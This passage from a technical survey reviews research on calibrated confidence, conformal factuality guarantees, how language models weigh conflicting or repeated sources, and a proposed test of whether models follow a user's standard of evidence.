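The small model's stated confidence carried over less well to SimpleQA. Its calibration error there was 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but far above GPT-5's 0.098. The model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so if most of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was around 50%. A user who set $t = 0.5$ and expected at least half of the answers to be right would have been badly misled. The critic's prediction, the best method on BeyondAIME, had an even higher calibration error on SimpleQA, 0.665.

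#### Confidence in single steps

The version that states a confidence for each step lets an interface highlight the steps below the user's threshold rather than delete them, which would often make the solution hard to follow. The training data only showed whether the final answer was right, so the researchers had to combine the step confidences into one number before calculating the reward.

Multiplying the step confidences can give a reasonable confidence for the whole solution without showing which step is doubtful. If a wrong ten-step solution has a confidence of 80% at every step, the product is 11%, but no single step stands out. With the lowest step confidence instead of the product, the model has to assign 11% to at least one step to give the whole solution the same confidence. With GPT-5 as the judge of each step, this version had a gain of 0.301, compared with 0.183 for multiplication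 and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

A threshold is more useful if the model's confidence changes when the user adds or removes evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who suspects iron deficiency in a patient who has been tired for two months, until blood tests point to coeliac disease. The paper uses this example to introduce SuffiCE, which trains a model to judge, before answering, whether it has enough evidence.

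They start with one problem and create several versions of it, each with a different selection of the evidence. A clinical case might include only the patient's history, or the history plus imaging, or the history plus laboratory tests. The model answers each version several times, and the share of right answers $\hat{p}$ becomes the training target. Then the model sees the same version with a choice between two tokens, one for answering now and one for seeking more information. The probability it gives to answering is its confidence $c$, and training reduces the loss

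$$L = -\hat{p}\log c - (1-\hat{p})\log(1-c)$$

which on average is smallest when $c$ equals the real success rate.

Ordinary calibration would not be enough for this purpose. Suppose a model answers a case correctly 20% of the time from the history alone and 80% of the time with the blood tests. A confidence of 50% in both situations would be calibrated on average, but it would give the doctor no reason to order the tests.

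Li, Shung and Stadie tested the method on two sets of clinical cases and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They padded nearly every MuSiQue version to three paragraphs by adding irrelevant ones, so the model could not judge the evidence by its length. The results below are for two of the four models on MuSiQue. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The other measure is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate.

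| MuSiQue | Brier score | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, untrained | 0.182 | 0.274 |
| Qwen 27B, confidence rescaled | 0.123 | 0.423 |
| Qwen 27B, SuffiCE | 0.092 | 0.717 |
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | 0.184 | 0.430 |
| Kimi K2.6, confidence rescaled | 0.142 | 0.431 |
| Kimi K2.6, SuffiCE | 0.134 | 0.632 |

The middle row for each model shows the untrained model's confidence after a simple correction curve is applied. On Kimi K2.6, this correction accounts for most of the improvement in the Brier score but barely changes the correlation, so the training mainly helps confidence follow the evidence.

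Evidence is "sufficient" here if the particular model usually answers correctly when given it, possibly with help from what the model learned in training. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. If a model can produce the answer from its training alone, its confidence should be high even when the supplied documents don't cover the question.

### Removing claims until an error rate holds

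None of these methods guarantees an error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm for image classifiers does, and Zong and colleagues describe a similar rule for accepting or rejecting short answers by stated confidence. Long answers can be partly right, so the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes doubtful claims to meet its guarantee. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from examples and needs no assumptions about how the model works.

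The procedure has four steps:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks each answer into separate claims.
2. **Score.** Every claim gets a score for how likely it is to be right. The best practical method in their tests generated five other answers to the same question and counted how many supported the claim.
3. **Calibrate.** People check the claims in a set of example answers against a reference source. The calibration score of each example is the highest score among its unsupported claims, because a cut-off at that level would remove all of them. Sorting the calibration scores gives the cut-off.
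4. **Remove.** For a new question, the program drops every claim that doesn't score above the cut-off, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

With $n$ calibration examples and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the calibration score with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an allowance of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

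This rank works if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 examples, so that nothing sets it apart from them. If we knew which of its claims were unsupported, it would have a calibration score too, and that score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90, in which case all the unsupported claims score at or below the cut-off and the program removes them.

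The Marie Curie biography from the section on fine-grained feedback shows the effect. Suppose all five other answers support the claims about Warsaw and the 1911 prize, three support the move to Paris, and two support the false claim about Rutherford. The biography would have a score of 2 if it were a calibration example. If it were instead a new answer and the cut-off were 3, the program would keep only the claims about Warsaw and the prize, removing the true claim about Paris along with the false one.

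A provider could store the 99 calibration scores and let each user choose $\alpha$. An allowance of 20% would use the 80th score, and an allowance of 1% would use the 99th, which is the highest. An allowance below 1% would need more calibration examples.

#### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then a leading model, with its answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They checked all the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers.

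| | Increase in answers without unsupported claims | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | From about 25% to 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | About 15 points, from around 75% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 15 points, from around 75% | About 10% |

The loss of detail is often tolerable. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. It removed nearly all the content of some other answers. For the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, it removed every claim and left only advice to use a search engine.

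The guarantee holds however bad the scores are. Even random scores would satisfy it, but the method would have to remove far more text because it would be as likely to remove true claims as false ones. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested the method on questions that require several searches, using Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Stricter targets raised the share of fully supported answers in all six configurations, but only by keeping fewer claims, and in some settings many answers ended up empty. The error rate is therefore meaningful only together with the number of claims kept.

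#### What the guarantee covers

An allowance of 10% means that, on average, at most 10% of answers will contain an unsupported claim. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be right, since one bad claim in a long biography makes the whole answer an error. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that only requires a chosen share of the claims to be right, but found that it saved little text from removal.

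The guarantee is an average over all questions like those in the calibration set. If half of the questions concern famous people and half obscure ones, an overall rate of 90% could combine 99% for the first group with 81% for the second. A user who asks only about obscure people would get the lower rate. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. In tests with 25 calibration examples, the actual rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If users start asking different kinds of question, the guarantee may no longer hold.

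Later work addresses some of these limits. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues whose guarantees hold across different subgroups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims to adjust the cut-off to each prompt. This requires more data, because some of it must be used to train the part that predicts the cut-off. The researchers generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies, films and landmarks, and had GPT-4o label the claims, so their guarantee is about agreement with GPT-4o's labels.

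Deleting claims one at a time can also remove claims that others depend on, as in a mathematical proof. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes coherent factuality, an approach that maps the claims each step relies on and keeps a step only together with its support. It assumes that someone knows the true dependencies, which may not be the case in practice.

Another improvement is to make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. If the model is unsure that Curie moved to Paris in 1891, it could write that she moved there in the 1890s. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) takes this approach and cites Goren and colleagues' earlier finding that making claims less specific can work better than removing them in long answers.

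Some guarantees with similar names cover something different. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a program that returns a set of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is right. That may suit a researcher who will check each candidate, but a reader who wants one reliable answer would still have to choose among them.

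### What a probability leaves out

All these methods give the user some control over how much error to accept. However, a threshold on the probability of being right does not determine which sources count as evidence or what to do when a claim lacks enough support.

The clinician from the previous section accepts only randomised trials that counted heart attacks or similar events. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to the claim that omeprazole lowers the level of clopidogrel's active form in the blood, and 0.80 to the claim that it does not cause more heart attacks in these patients. (Both numbers are invented.) The first claim rests on blood measurements and the second on trials the clinician accepts. Any threshold low enough to keep the second claim also keeps the first, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the first, which the clinician would reject. No value of $t$ reproduces the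 clinician's rule, because the rule depends on the kind of evidence behind a claim rather than on how likely the claim is to be true.

The journalist's requirement of two independent sources has the same problem. If a hundred websites copied a claim from one press release, that claim may well get the highest possible score in Mohri and Hashimoto's second step.

The confidence threshold doesn't determine what happens to claims that fall below it. Mohri and Hashimoto's program deletes them, which suits a journalist, but highlighting them would better suit a researcher collecting hypotheses.

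Conformal factuality can still take sources into account because, as Mohri and Hashimoto point out, its guarantee works with any definition of support, including the judgment of experts in a field. A hospital could have its specialists mark a claim as supported only if a suitable randomised trial backs it. The procedure would then find a cut-off for that standard, and the 10% allowance would refer to claims without such evidence.

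Scoring a claim by how often the model repeats it does little to distinguish trial findings from findings from blood samples, so some claims without trial support would have very high scores. A cut-off high enough to exclude them would also exclude most of the trial findings. To keep a useful amount of text, the hospital would need scores that reflect the kind of study behind each claim, and the program would need information about where each claim came from to produce them.

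## Letting the user say which evidence counts

The hospital's problem is the clinician's problem on a larger scale. A clinician can write the rule into a prompt in one line: state only what a randomised trial supports. To obey it, a model has to do four things:

1. find the relevant trials, or read the ones the user supplies;
2. recognise which documents report a trial that randomised the treatment in question;
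3. judge whether a trial supports the exact claim;
4. leave out or flag everything else.

A model that got each of these four steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right for only about 66% of claims. Researchers have tested most of the steps but seldom the whole sequence.

### Finding sources and recognising their kind

*ScholarQuest* (2026) tested three agents that search for academic papers. They did worst on requests with exclusions or narrow limits on scope, where their first 100 results contained on average only 18% to 19% of the relevant papers. The clinician's rule is a request of this kind, and its fallback is to tell the user that no trial answers the question. An agent that misses four out of five relevant papers could easily say this when such a trial exists.

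An agent also has to read enough of a source to see what kind it is. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agent built on an OpenAI model opened official documents and searched inside them. The one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 could also open pages but never did in 18 runs, and wrote its reports from the search results alone. Search results may be enough to learn that a trial took place, but they often don't show what it randomised.

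Answering from memory is even harder. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six gave no usable grades. The median accuracy of the others was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Giving models eight worked examples did not help.

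A simple classifier using the models' internal activations reached a median accuracy of 47%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain unexpressed information about the strength of evidence. The 47% poorly supports this because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have scored 49%. The classifier did rank better-supported claims above weaker ones more often than chance, but it relied largely on wording, and its ranking did not carry over to other grading systems.

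This test gave the models only the claim. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database that automatically scores trials for risk of bias, and nobody could reliably infer such a score from one sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well models grade evidence when they are given the study.

Some medical systems do give the model the study. *Med-R³* (2025) has a model sort each document into one of six levels, from systematic reviews and randomised trials down to expert opinion. *Med-R²* (2025) explains how such a hierarchy sets priorities when retrieved facts conflict. The designers fixed the hierarchy in advance, though a user could in principle write a different one into the same prompt. A single label per document would still be too coarse for the clinician, because the Italian study of clopidogrel patients would probably be classed with the trials even though it apparently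 did not assign PPIs at random.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) keeps richer records. It stores the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately, and links each medical claim to the passage that supports it and, where applicable, to the patients it concerns. A model with such records could apply the clinician's rule with much less guesswork. But somebody has to build these records, and the benchmark draws on about 40,000 vetted documents and excludes unvetted web pages.

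### How models weigh conflicting sources

Without instructions, models resolve disagreements between sources in ways few users would choose. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that argued for and against claims such as "aspartame causes cancer". They gave a model one "yes" paragraph and one "no" paragraph, in both orders, and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

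They then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the win rates again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The five models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. The prompts also included no web addresses, dates or instructions to prefer better evidence, so the experiment measured only the models' default behaviour.

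Models do respond when a prompt names the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented people, places and organisations so that memory could not help. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, first without sources and then with one source for each table. Their measure is the resulting change in the probability of an answer:

$$\text{preference for A's source} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources})$$

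Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two different users each supplied a table, the shift was 34 points. The average shift was only 6 points when a single table named both users as its source, and the models still preferred the government's.

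The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly to the number of people behind it. A journalist who requires two independent sources needs a model that gives more weight to one document reporting two separate witnesses than to two copies of the same text.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the source. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave small open models false statements, such as that grass is purple. Qwen2.5-7B answered in line with 90% of these when the prompt presented them as definite, and with 14% when it called them unverified rumours. Calling a statement definite adds no evidence for it, though a cautious reader might also discount a rumour.

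This sensitivity to authority was fragile. On questions about countries, adding redundant sentences that changed neither the facts nor the task shrank the gap between the high-authority and low-authority versions from 45 percentage points to 12. A model that handles sources well in a short prompt may therefore handle them differently when the prompt is longer.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reflects the quality of their evidence. The models answered science questions accompanied by evidence that always contained the right answer but varied in reliability. For example, it might come from a reputable source or an anonymous post, or from a controlled experiment or a single witness. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was more reliable, as they should. Their accuracy rose with recent and experimental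 evidence, but it was higher with the anonymous post than with the reputable source.

Contradictory evidence barely lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence on science questions. Its average confidence was 92.5% without evidence, 98.6% with good evidence, and 97.7% when the researchers also added negated versions of half the sentences. Accuracy hardly changed either, so the model had mostly followed the correct sentences, but a user could not have told from its confidence that the sources disagreed.

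#### Labels for sources

*Astute RAG* (2024) labels every passage by its origin. The model first writes about the question using only its training, and the program adds this text to passages from a web search. The model then groups the passages that agree, drops irrelevant ones and answers from the group it rates most reliable. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy across four question sets was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval.

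The labels account for little of that gain. In the comparison Huang reports, adding them raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.6 overall. The labels show only whether text came from the model's own memory or an external source, so they could not help the model distinguish a trial from a blog post. More informative labels might do better, but this experiment didn't test any.

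### Changing which source prevails

Developers can also intervene inside the model. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a technique similar to inference-time intervention. They give the model a question alone, such as what the capital of France is, and then the same question after a sentence claiming that it is Lyon. At the layer where the activations for the two prompts differ most in direction, they subtract one average from the other:

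$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar{h}_{\text{with false text}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$ to the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt pushes the answer towards the model's memory when $\alpha$ is positive and towards the supplied document when $\alpha$ is negative. On NQ-Swap, where the documents contain false names, a positive $\alpha$ raised the share of answers that matched memory from 33.7% to 56.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 32.8% to 80.9% on Gemma-2-9B. A negative $\alpha$ raised the share that matched the document from 49.4% to 55.5% on Llama.

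The same direction worked on other tasks, though often only slightly. Pushing Llama towards the supplied text raised its score from 62% to 82% on RGB and from 23.7% to 25.8% on CRAG, which uses ordinary retrieved pages. These RGB questions came with deliberately false documents, and the model scored by following them. As with context-aware decoding, the larger gain is therefore a success only for a user who wants the document to take precedence.

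Both pushes also reduced accuracy when no source conflicted with the model's memory. On questions Llama had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% with the push towards memory, and to between 86% and 92% with the push towards supplied text.

A provider could let users set $\alpha$ with a slider between memory and documents, a choice that a confidence threshold does not offer. But like the strength setting in context-aware decoding, the slider would not let users rank one document above another.

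### Checking that a source supports the sentence

Once a model has found an acceptable source, its claim still has to match that source. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, made checking this a standard procedure. Huang describes such evaluations as measuring whether the cited material covers the statement and whether each citation contributes support.

ALCE turns these questions into two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that either support their sentence alone or add to the support from the other citations. If a sentence about omeprazole cites the trial report, which fully supports it, and a press release about another drug, its recall is 1 and its precision is one half. A second language model usually judges whether passages support a sentence, so the scores reflect that model's mistakes.

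*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) has more recent figures for agents that write long cited reports. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claims and the average number of such citations per task. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| Research agent, 2025 | Citations that support the claim | Supported citations per report | Unsupported, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
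| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |

Gemini's agent gave by far the most supported citations and also the most unsupported ones. It might suit a reader who plans to check every citation, but Perplexity's agent would be safer for someone who won't check any. Newer agents have replaced all three.

None of these scores measures whether the source was good enough. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) includes a rubric that rates how well each type of source suits each subject. Peer-reviewed research gets 5 points for science, and community review sites and travel forums get 4 for travel and products. The rubric is sensible, but the researchers set the standard, and a travel journalist might well reject the forums.

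A user's standard of evidence can be easier to enforce when the model selects its sources before it writes. Models commonly write a sentence first and then find a citation for it. Huang describes an alternative in which the model selects exact passages, groups related ones, and then writes a sentence from each group. If the user accepts only randomised trials, a program could remove passages from any other source before the writing starts. The model could still add something from memory, but checking each sentence against its group should catch much of that.

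### Whether models obey limits on sources

Few studies have tested this directly. In one of the closest tests, Schuster and colleagues told models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess how credible those sources were, and ignore simple repetition. The instruction moved the models back towards the more credible source, but usually not far enough to restore their original order of preference. The models had to choose an answer without first writing out any reasoning, so the result may understate what newer reasoning models can do.

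Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The loss compares the copy $p_s$ with the original model $p_t$, on a prompt $U$ without repetition and a prompt $R$ with it:

$$L = 0.2\,D\big(p_t(U)\,\|\,p_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(p_t(U)\,\|\,p_s(R)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the copy's ordinary preferences, and the second trains it to respond to a repeated table as the original would if the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between a government source and no source, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the benefit carried over to new types of source.

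This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model treats sources. But the training preserved the original model's ranking. Serving different users would require the correct ranking to vary with the instruction in the prompt.

A short instruction can leave a research agent a lot to interpret. Sharma and Suchdev told agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to give special attention to either long-term growth or resilience. Of 24 reports, 21 took up the stated priority. Neither agent asked what the priority meant, and they interpreted it differently. In the growth reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent looked at the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet.

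The priority had no detectable effect on which sources either agent found or cited, although six runs per condition could be too few to detect a modest effect. The agents didn't disobey the user, who had asked for a focus and set no limit on sources. But "use only high-quality evidence" is about as vague as "resilience", and an agent would probably interpret it just as freely. An instruction such as "use only trials that randomised omeprazole and counted heart attacks" leaves much less room for interpretation.

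Agents may also favour familiar sites over the user's stated requirements. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results where the agent chose only one, and where one result met every requirement the other met plus one more. When the worse result came from a site the model generally preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the median model chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

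The agents chose the same item more often when it appeared under a preferred site's name. A prompt that countered preconceptions about sites reduced this preference. The requirements were about the items, not the sources, but a small trial on an unfamiliar site could plausibly be passed over in the same way.

General instruction-following scores can't fill this gap. DeepResearch Bench includes one, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines as adherence to a task's specific requirements. These can be anything from the topics a report covers to its format. IFEval, another common test, checks for things like length and required content. A model could do well on both and still cite an observational study to the clinician.

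### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should follow a user's instructions unless they conflict with OpenAI's own rules or with the instructions of the developer who built the application, so a request to rely only on randomised trials would normally be acceptable. The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranks answers in the same order as the rewards that Schulman proposed in 2023, with confident errors last. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since.

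Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be as confident as the evidence and sound reasoning justify, even when that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body. It should also admit when it doesn't know. Companies and users can change many of Claude's default behaviours within limits, but Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule.

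A strict evidence standard is compatible with that rule. If the clinician asks what randomised trials have shown, Claude can leave out a claim it considers likely on other grounds, because the question makes the restriction clear. The constitution also encourages Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want, which could justify a separate note when observational studies have found a rare harm. Neither company's rules show how often its models do this.

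### A test of the user's standard

A direct test would ask a model the same question under several stated standards and with several sets of documents. Suppose the question is whether an invented drug prevents strokes. The clinician accepts only randomised trials, the journalist requires two independent sources, and the researcher collects hypotheses that rest on at least one observation. Experts would write down the correct response for each combination in advance:

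| Documents supplied | Clinician | Journalist | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial and a separate observational study, both finding fewer strokes | State the claim | State the claim | Keep it, noting the trial |
| Two separate observational studies finding fewer strokes | Say that no trial answers the question | State the claim | Keep it, labelled as untested in trials |
| One observational study and two news reports about it | Say that no trial answers the question | Leave the claim out | Keep it, labelled as untested in trials |
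| A web page claiming that a trial found fewer strokes, and the trial report, which found no difference | Say that the trial found no difference | Leave the claim out | Leave the claim out |
| Nothing relevant | Say that no trial answers the question | Leave the claim out | Leave the claim out |

Because the drug is invented, the model can't answer from what it learned in training. A second set of questions should use real drugs, including some for which the model learned a claim that the documents don't support.

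The score would come from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In some pairs the correct response changes, as when the clinician's standard replaces the journalist's for two observational studies. In others it stays the same, as when the documents appear in a different order, one of them appears twice, or the prompt gains a redundant sentence of the kind that Shih and colleagues used. This gives two measures:

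$$\text{responsiveness} = \frac{\text{pairs with both responses correct}}{\text{pairs where the response should change}}$$

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{pairs with both responses correct}}{\text{pairs where the response should stay the same}}$$

A model that ignores the user's standard of evidence gives the same response to two prompts that differ only in that standard. When the two standards require different responses, the same response can't be right under both, so the model's responsiveness is zero. Its stability might still be high. If 80% of the pairs required no change, the model's combined score could reach 80%, so evaluators should report responsiveness and stability separately.

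Each prompt should run several times, because responses to the same prompt vary. Sharma and Suchdev dealt with this by comparing the differences between conditions with those between repeated runs. Asking the model to end with a fixed choice, such as "state", "leave out" or "flag", would avoid some of the problems with automatic judges, though someone would still have to check that the text matches the choice.

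To test a decoding or fine-tuning method, researchers would run the same model with and without it. The method might raise accuracy under one standard while leaving responsiveness unchanged, as the argument about these methods implies. It might also lower responsiveness, for example by training the model to rely on Wikipedia regardless of which sources the user asks it to use.

Three versions of the test would help show where a model fails. The easiest supplies documents with correct labels for the kind of study and what it randomised. The second omits the labels, so the model has to work this out from the text, and the hardest also requires it to find the documents. A large drop in performance from the first version to the second would suggest trouble recognising kinds of evidence, and a drop from the second to the third would suggest trouble with the search. A model that fails even with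 correct labels either cannot judge whether a document supports a claim or does not follow the rule.
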